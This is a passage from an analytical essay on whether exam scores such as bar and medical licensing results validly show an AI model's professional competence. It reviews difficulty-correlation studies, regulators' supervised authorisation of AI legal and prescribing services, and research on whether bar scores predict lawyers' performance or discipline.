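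Most recent comparisons use medical examinations, for which question-by-question human results are available. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 667 questions from the United States medical licensing examination and used the Rasch model to estimate how difficult each question was for them. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) used the same questions and another set from the licensing examination for physician assistants, and looked at 13 models one at a time. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* covers more than 6,000 questions, and *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination* covers two sittings of a test for anaesthetists.

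| Examination | Source | Rank correlation between difficulty for people and for models |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | Li and colleagues | 0.13 |
| US medical licensing, best single model | Xiong and colleagues | 0.27 |
| US physician assistants, best single model | Xiong and colleagues | 0.27 |
| German medical licensing, first part | *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* | 0.32 |
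| German medical licensing, second part | *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* | 0.33 |
| Polish anaesthesiology, autumn 2024 | *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination* | 0.36 |
| Polish anaesthesiology, spring 2025 | *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination* | 0.35 |

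These correlations are all positive but far below 1. This is better support for Sühr and colleagues than their own personality example, because it comes from real licensing questions and, in most cases, from many models.

However, part of the gap is an artefact. For about three quarters of the questions in Li and colleagues' data, at least 90% of the models answered correctly, which leaves little variation in difficulty to rank. Xiong and colleagues found higher correlations (0.33 and 0.39) when they replaced right-or-wrong marks with the probability that a model assigned to the correct option. Models apparently assign somewhat lower probability to the correct option on questions that people find hard, even when the models answer correctly.

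The rest of the gap looks real. More than 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions in the hardest third for people, only slightly below the figure for the whole set. Questions that many medical students get wrong are hardly harder for these models than the others. Difficulty for people had a clearer effect in the Polish examination, where models scored 66% on questions that most people got wrong and 87% on the rest.

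The subject seems to matter too. *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024) reports correlations of 0.87 for GPT-3.5 and 0.78 for GPT-4 on college algebra, which is close to agreement. This may be because algebra problems are hard when they have many steps, and both people and models can make a mistake at any step. A medical question may be hard only because the fact is obscure, which matters much less for a model trained on a large part of the medical literature. If so, examinations in law and tax, which contain many obscure rules, may resemble medical examinations more than algebra tests.

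Li and colleagues looked for medical questions that were among the easiest third for people but that fewer than half of the models could answer, and found none. Their data do not support the fear that a model might answer obscure questions but fail easy ones.

The evidence is much thinner for law. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, ran a mock Thai bar examination with 42 people and eight models. Examiners wrote three new essay questions, so no model could have seen them, and marked the answers without knowing that any came from a model. Each question carried 10 marks, and the conventional pass mark was 15 out of 30.

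| | Partners' liability | Directors' authority | Shareholders' challenge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 42 people | 3.86 | 4.45 | 3.73 | 12.04 |
| Mean of 8 models | 3.00 | 5.25 | 4.88 | 13.12 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2 | 7 | 7 | 16 |

The models did worse than the people on the partnership question and better on the other two. Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggest that the other two reward more mechanical matching of rules to facts, while the partnership question requires candidates to separate the partners' duties to each other from their liability to outsiders. They may be right, but the gap was less than one mark, which could easily be chance with only eight models whose marks on that question ranged from 0 to 9. The differences between models are more striking. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same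 total with different strengths, and GPT-5.4 Pro passed despite scoring 2 on partnership.

These results strengthen the doubt about passing scores, which experts set with a barely competent person in mind. A model that just reaches the passing score may know more than the experts assumed in some areas and less in others, and no one can tell which from the total score.

### How far the objection reaches

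A developer can avoid much of the objection by claiming less. The claim that a model correctly answers legal questions like those on the bar examination attributes no human trait to it. Supporting it requires fair test conditions and enough questions that the model has not seen, but no theory of what goes on inside the model. Such a claim can still be useful, for example to a firm that wants a quick answer about which rule applies to a merchant's offer. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models, at least models trained on the same data. They object to treating the score as a measurement of something broader, and competence to practise law is clearly broader.

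They also show only that nobody should assume invariance, not that it is absent. Researchers can test for it, and some have begun to do so with models as the test-takers. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the same school mathematics problems in several languages, including how sharply each problem separates strong models from weak ones, which plays the same role as the loading. The average correlation of this property between languages was only 0.10. If translating a problem changes what it measures that much, replacing a law graduate with a model probably changes it too.

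Invariance may be hardest to test in the models that people most want to use. Factor analysis depends on variation in the answers, so it cannot use a question that every model answers correctly, just as Sühr and colleagues could not use the 18 statements that GPT-4 always answered the same way. As models approach perfect scores on an examination, their results contain less information about what the examination measures in them.

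Defenders of examinations can also reply that people differ in how they reach their answers. One graduate works out the rule on merchants' offers from its purpose, another has memorised a flashcard, and a third eliminates the two least plausible options. Examiners give all three the same mark, so if unusual methods made a score meaningless, many lawyers' scores would be meaningless too.

People and models can both reach the right answer for the wrong reason, but they may do so at different rates. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes an experiment on this in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a talk she gave in 2025. Her group gave people and three reasoning models visual puzzles, each built around a simple rule, and asked them to solve each puzzle and state its rule. When people solved a puzzle, they stated the intended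 rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. These models therefore got the right answer for the wrong reason about three times as often as people did. The puzzles did not involve law or accounting, where the proportions may be quite different.

The objection is therefore strongest against the inference that a model that scores as well as a competent lawyer has a competent lawyer's abilities. That inference relies on correlations between tested and untested skills that researchers have observed, or at least assumed, only in people. The same problem applies to reports that a model reached some percentile of human candidates. The percentile is an accurate measure of how many candidates the model outscored, but not of how it would rank among them as a lawyer.

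The objection is much weaker against the claim that a model with a high score knows a lot of law. Most of Sühr and colleagues' evidence concerns personality and intelligence, and it is debatable whether models have these traits at all. Legal knowledge is easier to check, since anyone can ask the model about the merchant's rule again with different facts. A very low score is also still fairly strong evidence that a model is not competent to advise, provided that it gave its answers in the required form, because any adviser needs the tested knowledge.

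## The case for a pass as a minimum requirement and no more

Someone can accept most of the doubts about giving models human examinations and still want models to take them. On this view, a pass justifies only a closer look at the model, and its authority to act should depend on further evidence, usually from supervised work.

### Why a fail is stronger evidence than a pass

All the numbers in this example are invented. A law firm is considering 1,000 AI systems, of which 500 are adequate for the work it has in mind. On a bar examination, 98% of the adequate systems pass, but so do 70% of the inadequate ones.

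| Invented example | Adequate systems | Inadequate systems | Chance that a system with this result is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 490 | 350 | 58% |
| Fail | 10 | 150 | 6% |

Before seeing any results, the firm should give each system a 50% chance of being adequate. A pass raises that only to 58%, while a fail cuts it to about 6%. Adequate systems pass 98% of the time and inadequate ones 70%, so a pass multiplies the odds of adequacy by a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.70, which turns even odds into 1.4 to 1. Adequate systems fail 2% of the time and inadequate ones 30%, so a fail multiplies the odds by 0.02 / 0.30, which turns even odds into 1 to 15.

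The asymmetry depends on how often adequate and inadequate systems pass. If only 10% of inadequate systems passed, a pass would raise the chance of adequacy to 91%, and the firm should take it seriously. If 98% of them passed, the firm would learn nothing from either a pass or a fail. Nobody knows the real figure, because measuring it would require judging many systems' work separately from their scores. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that examinations overweight recall is a reason to expect inadequate models to pass more often than inadequate law graduates.

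A fail is strong evidence of inadequacy only if adequate systems hardly ever fail. Some might fail because they answer in the wrong format, as Llama 4 Scout did on the Korean questions. If a tenth of adequate systems failed, a failing system would still have a 25% chance of being adequate. Testers should rule out such faults before rejecting a system.

Further evidence helps most if it is hard for inadequate systems to fake. Suppose the firm runs a supervised trial of the 840 systems that passed the examination, and 90% of the adequate systems and 20% of the inadequate ones succeed. That leaves 441 adequate systems and 70 inadequate ones, so the chance that a remaining system is adequate rises to 86%. A second written examination would probably add much less, because mostly the same systems would pass it.

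### Checking examination questions against real cases

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should use hospital records to determine how much a right answer on an examination is worth in practice before they use a benchmark to judge models. They found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models relied on benchmarks made from medical examinations.

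To show that such a check is feasible, they took MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing examination. They classified the correct answer to each question as a drug or a diagnosis and looked up its code in a standard medical vocabulary. They then searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten notes in which the physician's assessment and plan included that drug or diagnosis. This matched each question with ten real cases that required roughly the same knowledge.

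| Model | MedQA questions correct | Real cases correct | Real cases correct when the model had answered the matching question correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

The correlation between the two scores across these seven models is about −0.06, which is effectively zero, although Alaa and colleagues describe it as modest. Seven models are too few to show whether the scores are related, but a hospital that had picked the model with the best examination score would have missed the one that did best on its patients.

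Individual answers were more informative than the ranking. On average, the models got 36% of the real cases right, and 45% where they had answered the matching question correctly. If every question counts equally, these figures imply about 23% where they had answered it wrongly. Knowledge of the fact evidently helped, but even after answering the question correctly, the models on average got more than half of the matching cases wrong.

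These models are old, and current ones would surely do much better on both measures. The comparison also has problems. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which lowered its score for reasons that may have had little to do with medical knowledge. Alaa and colleagues concede that two cases with the same answer are not necessarily similar. The answers were also judged against a physician's decisions, and physicians make mistakes.

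A law firm could run the same check on its closed files. For the question about the dealer's promise to hold ten drills at a fixed price, it would need ten past matters in which the rule on merchants' written offers decided the advice. It would give the model each file as it stood before the lawyer advised, then compare the model's advice with the lawyer's. The first difficulty would be finding the ten matters. Hospitals record drugs and diagnoses in standard codes, but a contract file may be labelled only "commercial dispute", so lawyers would have to read and sort the files.

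Marking would be harder too. The outcome of a case is a poor guide to the quality of the advice, because a well-advised client can still lose in court and many clients settle before the advice is tested. The firm would need at least two experienced lawyers to mark the model's advice and the original lawyer's without knowing which was which.

Some accounting work is easier to assess. A program can compare the figures in a tax return, and the tax authority may have since corrected some of them. Audits are harder, because the auditor may have missed a misstatement even if nobody challenged the opinion. The most useful audit files would be those in which an error was discovered later, with everything after the date of the original opinion removed.

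Confidentiality is an obstacle in all three professions. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals test benchmarks on their own records and publish only the validation scores. Law and accounting firms could do the same.

### How the professions license people

Accountancy already treats its examination as one requirement among several. To license someone as a CPA, states also require a degree and practical experience, traditionally at least a year, which a licensed CPA must verify. Law has relied more heavily on its examination, and in most states a law graduate who passes the bar exam and the character review needs no supervised experience.

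ABA Journal's *Large majority of test-takers pass first step* describes Nevada's new three-part process for licensing lawyers. Candidates who have earned 42 law school credits can take a closed-book test of 100 multiple-choice questions on general legal principles. In the first sitting of this test, 76% passed. After graduating, candidates take three two-hour performance tests, which the state will first hold in January 2027. They also need 60 hours of supervised work with clients, for example in a law school clinic.

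Nevada's plan requires candidates to pass every part. Joan Howarth, a law professor who served on the commission that developed the plan, told the ABA Journal that strength in one area will no longer compensate for weakness in another. The Uniform Bar Examination allows such compensation because only the total score counts. Nevada's rule, like the subject minimums in the Korean examinations, would stop a model's good recall from hiding weaknesses elsewhere.

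Nevada decided to drop the national multiple-choice test after a study found little relation between its lawyers' bar scores and ratings of their work. Rick Trachok of the state's Board of Bar Examiners said he would not have been willing to do so without the study, according to UC Law SF, the San Francisco law school whose dean co-wrote it. Nevada still begins with a multiple-choice test of its own, which is consistent with that finding if the test is meant to stop people who lack basic knowledge, not to pick out good lawyers. The supervised part lasts only sixty hours, about a week and a half of full-time work, which is too little to see how a candidate handles a matter that lasts for months.

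More evidence comes from California, where law graduates have practised under supervision with provisional licences. In *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing*, Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman (2024) analysed data from more than 4,000 law graduates and licensed lawyers in two related Californian programmes. They conclude that supervised practice lets a state assess a broader range of skills and legal knowledge than a two-day written examination can. Candidates found supervisors easily. Women of colour, men of colour and white women were all significantly more likely than white men to use the programmes, although sceptics had warned that such routes would increase bias.

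Merritt and colleagues, who advocate reform, acknowledge that their data provide no information about reliability. This is a serious gap, because medical examiners who tried to assess students at the bedside failed because their judgements were unreliable. Oregon has a partial remedy. Candidates there compile portfolios of their supervised work, including material on client counselling and negotiation, and the bar examiners assess the portfolios independently.

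Oregon's method would suit models well. A model's work is easy to record in full, and a firm can give the same file to the model twenty times or show one answer to five assessors. The reliability of supervised practice should therefore be far easier to measure with models than it has been with graduates.

Not every state has followed Nevada. California considered a similar process but decided in July 2026 to adopt the NextGen bar examination instead.

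### How regulators have admitted AI services

Regulators in England and Utah have had to decide whether an AI service may deal with the public, and their published requirements do not include passing a professional examination.

In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that provides its services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. A user uploads the unpaid invoice, and the system checks whether there is a claim and drafts a letter to the debtor. If the debtor doesn't pay, it can prepare the court claim and support the user up to trial. A polite reminder costs £2, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

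Authorisation took eight months. The SRA sought reassurance that the firm had ways to check the quality of its work, keep client information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. Garfield may not propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing it, and it needs the client's approval for each step. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. Philip Young, an experienced litigator who co-founded the firm, told Legal Futures that he was checking every document the system generated and would move to sampling them according to risk once he was confident of their quality.

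The SRA's announcement mentions no examination of the system. Examinations matter only indirectly, through the qualified solicitors who take responsibility for the system's work. In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, which handles immigration questions. A spokesperson told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that the SRA had authorised LawFairy in the same way as any other law firm.

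Utah's approach relies more on numbers. The state's Office of AI Policy can relax a rule for one company for a limited time if the agency responsible for it agrees. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its app to issue first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
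|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | The app prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The app may prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the app must also block or refer anyone who is pregnant, under 18 or severely affected. Outside clinicians and a working group of the state's medical board reviewed the proposal before the office approved it. The office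 does not mention a licensing examination in its account of this vetting, and it emphasises that an agreement does not license an AI company to practise a regulated profession.

Agreement with physicians is a lower standard than it may appear. If physicians approve 96% of routine requests (an invented figure), a program that approves every request will agree with them 96% of the time. Utah's rules partly guard against this by also requiring the system to catch every "hard stop", a condition under which it must refuse to continue. The numbers of patients are also small. If none of 500 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 170, at 95% confidence. That rate may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would be alarming for advice that could cause someone to lose their house.

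An earlier Utah pilot shows how much can depend on such details. The company Doctronic began renewing existing prescriptions by AI in January 2026, and its own data showed more than 99% agreement with doctors, a state spokesperson told Axios (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter strongly recommending that the state suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state kept the pilot but has since changed one of its conditions. Lighter supervision could originally begin after 250 prescriptions in total. It now requires 250 for each group of medicines, so a good record with one group no longer counts towards another.

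Garfield and Nolla support only half of the middle position. Both regulators based authority on conditions, supervision and accountable people, but neither announced that it had first demanded a pass. They had good reason not to demand one, because a system that recovers small debts well might fail a bar examination, where most questions concern matters it will never handle. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of adequate debt-recovery systems pass and 30% of inadequate ones do. A fail would then lower the chance that a system is adequate only from 50% to 46%. A pass makes sense as a minimum requirement for a system that takes questions from across a profession, but not for one with a narrow task.

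### The price of supervised trials

Supervised trials are slower and more expensive than examinations, which a model can finish in minutes. Nolla's first two stages take at least twelve weeks, and two physicians have to read every early prescription. Checking legal work costs even more, because a lawyer who checks a brief properly has to read the cases it cites. A small developer may be unable to pay for this supervision, so requiring it could favour large companies whether or not their systems are better.

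Trials also expose real clients to mistakes. In Nolla's first stage a physician can stop a bad prescription, but from the second stage on, the patient may have used the cream before anyone reviews the case. A patient can easily stop using a cream, but a client whose adviser misses a filing deadline may lose the claim for good. The Utah Office of AI Policy is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. This is sensible, but trials therefore produce the least evidence about the most dangerous work, as do the supervised beginners Kane described. Tests on closed files put no client at risk, so it would be reasonable to run them before any live trial.

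The supervision itself may be poor. Legal Futures' *Competence in an AI world* (2026) points out that neither the SRA nor the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, provides a practical way to assess whether a lawyer's oversight of AI-assisted work is effective. Young told Thomas that lawyers rarely need to change what Garfield produces, and that human checking may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". He could be right about Garfield, but lawyers who had stopped reading carefully would also make few corrections. A firm could check by adding a few deliberate errors to the drafts and counting how many the lawyers catch.

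Perhaps the most awkward objection is that the evidence can go out of date. A developer can replace the model behind a service overnight, whereas a lawyer is still the same person after gaining a licence. Utah's pilots can run for up to 12 months without an extension, and leading developers release new models more often than that. Results from the old model are some evidence about the new one, especially if the rest of the system is unchanged, but a model that is better on average can still be worse at a particular task.

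Regulators could require a company to keep the same model throughout a trial, though this would deny clients the benefit of a better one. Alternatively, the company could save the cases that physicians or lawyers have already decided, run every new version on them before release, and briefly return to full supervision if the answers differ much. It could also rerun an examination at the same time for very little money. If the new version failed an examination that the old one had passed, the company would have good reason to hold it back until someone found out why.

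## Do bar examination scores predict how lawyers perform?

A model's bar exam score would be a promising sign of good legal work if lawyers with higher scores reliably did better work. If scores hardly predict the work of lawyers, for whom NCBE designed the exam, anyone who cites a model's score needs some other argument. Very few researchers have studied whether bar scores predict how well lawyers perform.

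Howarth (2020), in *The Professional Responsibility Case for Valid and Nondiscriminatory Bar Exams*, blames the neglect partly on a gap in American civil rights law. An employer whose hiring test rejects one racial group much more often than another must show that the test is related to the job. Bar examinations produce such differences, and in 2021 the first-time pass rate was 24 percentage points higher for white law graduates than for Black graduates. But federal courts decided in the 1970s that bar examiners are not employers, so the rule does not bind them. In 1975, an appeals court upheld Georgia's examination even though it accepted that nobody had ever done a professional validation study. Examiners could keep relying on content evidence, and Kane never expected the examination to predict future performance.

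### The Nevada study

The best evidence is the study that led Nevada to change how it licenses lawyers. It began as an argument between David Faigman, the dean of a San Francisco law school, and Rick Trachok of Nevada's Board of Bar Examiners. Faigman had long doubted that multiple-choice questions could measure competence, and in 2017 he attacked California's high passing score in the Los Angeles Times, according to UC Law SF (2025). Trachok defended the examination. Faigman asked him whether California's lawyers were better than New York's just because their passing score was higher, and neither had any data, according to McDonald Carano, Trachok's law firm. But Trachok had access to Nevada's scores, so they designed a study together.

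For *Putting the Bar to the Test*, Scott, Goggin and colleagues (2024), including Faigman and Trachok, wrote to all 1,414 lawyers who had taken Nevada's bar examination between 2014 and February 2020 and then joined the state's bar. They offered each lawyer a $10 gift card and some credit towards compulsory training, and 524 (37%) took part. Each participant named two supervisors, two peers and a judge who could assess their work.

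The raters used scales that Marjorie Shultz and Sheldon Zedeck, two professors at Berkeley, had published in 2011. Shultz and Zedeck had interviewed lawyers, teachers and students and identified 26 factors that make a lawyer effective, such as writing persuasively and identifying the relevant facts of a case. For each factor, they wrote examples of how a lawyer at each level of performance would behave, then asked 9,555 law school alumni whether the examples fitted the levels. Raters therefore match a lawyer to a description when they choose a score, which should make different raters' scores more consistent. In Nevada, the outside raters scored all 26 factors from 1 to 5, and the lawyers rated themselves on five of them.

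Scott and colleagues then compared the ratings with each lawyer's scores on their first attempt at the examination. They used Tobit models, a form of regression for outcomes that pile up at the end of a scale, and controlled for the lawyer's age, gender, race, time since the examination and survey wave. The first column of figures in the table shows the largest share of the variation in any group's ratings that scores alone explained. The other columns show the change in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in score, as a percentage of five points. An asterisk marks statistically significant results.

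| First-attempt score | Variation explained, at most | Self | Peers | Supervisors | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole examination | 12% | 1%* | 0% | 2%* | 4%* |
| Multiple choice | 10% | 2%* | 0% | 2%* | 3% |
| Performance test | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Nevada essays | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3%* |
| Ethics essay alone | 7% | 0% | −1% | 1% | 2% |

Compared with lawyers who failed the bar examination on their first attempt, those who passed rated themselves 1% higher and were rated 1% higher by peers, 5% higher by supervisors and 6% higher by judges. Only the difference in supervisors' ratings was statistically significant.

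Scott and colleagues conclude that these effects lack practical significance and that the examination, as Nevada gave it, does not support valid inferences about how effective a lawyer will be. Nevada's Supreme Court approved the new licensing process in May 2025, according to Weatherford's *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering* (2025).

### How small are the effects?

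The percentages make the relationship look weaker than it is. A change of 4% of five points is 0.2 points. Hardly anyone received less than 3 on the scale from 1 to 5, so nearly all the ratings fall within a range of two points, and 0.2 is a tenth of that.

Standard deviations give a fairer picture of the size of these changes. The self-ratings had a standard deviation of 0.44, so their change of 1%, or 0.05 points, is small, at about a tenth of a standard deviation. The 12% of variation explained by the scores probably refers to the judges' ratings, because those changed the most. If so, the scores and the judges' ratings have a correlation of about 0.35, and a lawyer who scored one standard deviation higher received, on average, a rating about a third of a standard deviation higher.

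If two Nevada lawyers were chosen at random, a correlation of 0.35 means that the one with the higher bar score would get the higher rating from judges about 61% of the time, assuming that both measures follow a normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.1, the figure would be about 53%. A client with no other information would do slightly better to choose the lawyer with the higher score, but would still often choose wrongly.

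The relationship is also unlikely to be due to chance. Scott and colleagues estimated 24 effects, of which seven were significant, when about one would be expected by chance. All seven linked higher scores to better performance. Their phrase "little relationship" fits the peer ratings and self-ratings, but it understates the relationship with the judges' ratings.

The performance test is the part of the examination that most resembles a lawyer's work, so it might have been expected to predict lawyers' performance better than it did. This raises a doubt about replacing examinations with realistic tasks. The most likely explanation is that the test is too short. As Kane points out, doing well on one legal task is weak evidence of doing well on the next, and a score based on one or two tasks depends so much on luck that it could hardly correlate strongly with anything. Luck can even out over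 the 200 questions in the multiple-choice part.

### Who is missing from the data

All 524 lawyers had eventually passed. Leaving out people who never did usually lowers the correlation, because the remaining lawyers differ less from one another in what the examination measures. Psychometricians call this range restriction and correct for it with the formula

r_c = u·r / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation in the restricted group, and u is the standard deviation of scores among all candidates divided by the standard deviation in the restricted group. The result, r_c, estimates the correlation among all candidates. If r is 0.2 and u is 1.5, then r_c is 0.3 / √1.05, or about 0.29.

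A u of 1.5 is probably too high for Nevada. Scott and colleagues used first-attempt scores, and 84 of their lawyers (16%) had failed at first, so the sample includes many low scores. Few graduates never pass. *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public* (Markovic, 2022) reports that almost 90% of the 2017 graduates of accredited American law schools passed a bar examination within two years, and an older study put the eventual figure at 95%. If the people missing from the sample were exactly the lowest-scoring tenth of a normal distribution, u would be about 1.2, which would raise a correlation of 0.35 to only about 0.4.

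The formula assumes that the relationship between scores and performance follows the same straight line below the passing score as above it. Examiners have reason to doubt this, because a lawyer who knows almost no contract law may do clients serious damage, while a little extra knowledge may make hardly any difference among lawyers who already know a fair amount. If so, the examination could keep out people who would seriously harm clients and still predict very little about performance among those who pass. Data on people who passed cannot show whether this is true, even after careful correction.

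Scott and colleagues reply that about half of the 84 lawyers who failed at first received ratings at or above the average. This is limited evidence about the people whom the examination kept out, because the 84 later passed, often presumably after learning more law. In the same data, supervisors rated first-time passers a quarter of a point higher, the largest significant difference in the study.

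Disagreement between raters also makes any real relationship harder to detect. Ratings from supervisors, peers and judges correlated only modestly with one another, perhaps because each group sees a different side of a lawyer's work or because each rating contains a good deal of error. Error in a rating moves its correlations with other measures towards zero. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the rating's reliability. If the judges' ratings had a reliability of 0.5 (an invented figure), a correlation of 0.35 would become about 0.49.

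The lawyers also chose their own raters, and few who were struggling would have chosen their harshest supervisor. The lawyers' average rating of themselves was 4.2 out of 5, and the outside raters' averages were all higher. With so many ratings near the top of the scale, it was hard to distinguish excellent lawyers from good ones. Lawyers who were doing badly may also have ignored the invitation to take part. Choosing lenient raters and ignoring the invitation probably both weaken the measured relationship between bar scores and performance, but the size of the effect is unknown.

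The ratings also may not measure competence. Someone who rated a lawyer highly on one of the 26 factors tended to rate that lawyer highly on all of them. Scott and colleagues take this as a sign that the factors share a single underlying quality, which they call lawyering effectiveness. But the pattern could equally reflect the rater's general impression of the lawyer. A supervisor who likes a junior colleague may give high marks for writing, judgement and negotiation without having seen the colleague negotiate much.

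In *Bar Exam News* (2023), published in the state bar's magazine, Nevada Lawyer, Faigman and Trachok go further than the data allow. They say the examination rests on the premise that a higher score means a better-qualified candidate, and that the results refute using the examination as the only test of minimum competence. Examiners such as Kane reject that premise. The study is a good test of what many employers and journalists believe about bar scores, but a poor test of the examiners' more modest claim that people who score below the passing line are unsafe.

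The same formula shows how much a correlation across models of all sizes could shrink among the few that a law firm would consider. Suppose that examination scores and the quality of legal work correlate at 0.7 across all models, and that scores among the models the firm is considering have a quarter of the spread (both numbers are invented). With u = 0.25, the correlation among those models is only about 0.24.

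### Scores and professional discipline

Before the Nevada study, researchers mostly looked at whether lawyers with weak examination results were disciplined by state authorities. Disciplinary records are public and don't depend on raters who might favor the lawyer. But discipline is rare, and this measure treats all lawyers who avoid it as equally competent. About 0.25% of American lawyers were disciplined in 2019, and the rates in Alabama and Iowa were ten times those in Alaska and Rhode Island.

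The law professor Jeffrey Kinsler studied 7,256 lawyers in Tennessee, using examination results from 2005 to 2014. The discipline rate was 8.64 per 1,000 among those who passed on the first attempt and 15.77 per 1,000 among those who needed two, according to Above the Law's *Failed The Bar Exam* (2018). Kinsler attributes this to lack of diligence and incompetence, which he says cause people to fail the examination and later to neglect their clients. The second rate is nearly twice the first, but both are low enough that 7,256 lawyers would produce only about 60 to 115 disciplinary cases.

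Anderson and Muller (2019), in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, studied a much larger group, using the public records of 240,707 lawyers who joined the California bar between 1975 and 2016. At the time of the study, law deans were pressing the state to lower its passing score of 1440 out of 2,000. California does not publish individual scores, so Anderson and Muller estimated each lawyer's score as the average for that lawyer's law school, which they predicted from its students' typical score on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). A regression on about 105,000 lawyers gave these chances of public discipline over a 35-year career.

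| Estimated bar score | Predicted chance of discipline |
|---|---|
| 1330 | 19% |
| 1350 | 16.8% |
| 1440 | 8.8% |
| 1552.5, the average for first-time passers | 3.7% |

These figures are less reliable than they look because every graduate of a law school gets the same estimated score, so the regression compares schools, not individual lawyers. The first two rows are also extrapolations, since California admitted nobody with a score below 1440 in that period. Anderson and Muller concede that if the relationship is a straight line, the figure for 1330 would be nearer 15% than 19%.

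Their second comparison, which does not depend on the LSAT, is better because it uses facts about individuals. Most people who join the California bar in December have just passed at the first attempt, while more than half of those who join in June had failed before. After 35 years, 4.7% of the December group and 9.1% of the June group had a disciplinary record. After adjusting for the mix of first-time passers and repeaters in each group, Anderson and Muller estimate that the rate is about 3.8% for first-time passers and over 12% for repeaters.

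Law professor William Wesley Patton thinks both studies show much less than their supporters claim. His main point in *144 is not the answer* (2017) is that Anderson and Muller themselves admit they have not shown that low scores cause misconduct. *A Rebuttal to Kinsler's and to Anderson and Muller's Studies* (2019) adds that the data do not justify the restrictions on entry to law schools and the profession that the two studies seem to favour. Patton also notes that some misconduct, such as that of prosecutors, rarely leads to sanctions, so disciplinary records are an unrepresentative sample of misconduct.

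A likely alternative cause is where lawyers work. Graduates of less selective schools, who tend to have lower bar scores, more often work alone or in small firms. They handle divorces and criminal cases, which generate many complaints, and they may have no one to answer the phone, whereas a large-firm lawyer with the same habits has an assistant who returns clients' calls. Markovic cites an estimate that solo and small-firm lawyers receive over 90% of discipline.

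In Connecticut, Leslie Levin and colleagues had the individual data that Anderson and Muller lacked, including grades, law schools and LSAT scores. They found that failing the bar examination predicted discipline, but not after they controlled for grades and law school rank. Markovic concludes that the examination has no independent effect. Anderson and Muller answer that grades predict bar scores so well that controlling for them removes much of what the examination measures. Both readings fit the data, because people who do well in law school also tend to do well on the bar examination and avoid discipline, which makes the effects of law school and bar performance hard to separate statistically.

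The cause may not matter much to an employer of lawyers, because a score associated with later discipline is useful even if small firms are the real reason. It matters a great deal when the score belongs to a model, since that score does not reflect the selectivity of a law school or predict whether the model will have an office assistant. Only the part of the relationship that comes from legal knowledge could carry over to models, and that part may be small, because few disciplinary cases are about knowledge. In Connecticut, 4% of violations concerned competence, and most involved matters such as failing to communicate, mishandling clients' money or conflicts of interest.

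California often makes lawyers resit the bar examination before it will reinstate them after discipline. Between 2011 and 2018, only 37 of 360 such attempts (10.3%) succeeded, which Anderson and Muller regard as further support for a link between low scores and misconduct. That pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing how lawyers of the same age in good standing would have done, and a small experiment by Foster, published in 2021, suggests that they might also have done badly. Foster gave a simulated version of the multiple-choice part to 16 practising lawyers, all of them "super lawyers", a label that a rating service gives to prominent practitioners. None reached a passing score, and those who had practised longest got the fewest questions right.

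Scott and colleagues point out that Foster's volunteers had no reason to try hard, and 16 people are too few to represent the profession. Still, the result makes the resit figures much less damning, because forgetting probably explains much of both. It also casts doubt on Kane's claim that the tested knowledge is necessary for competent practice. A tax lawyer can evidently do without most of criminal procedure, and can look up the rule on merchants' offers if a client asks about it. Roughly the reverse is true of models, which remember the rules that Foster's lawyers had forgotten but are less competent at legal work.

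### Lawyers admitted without an examination

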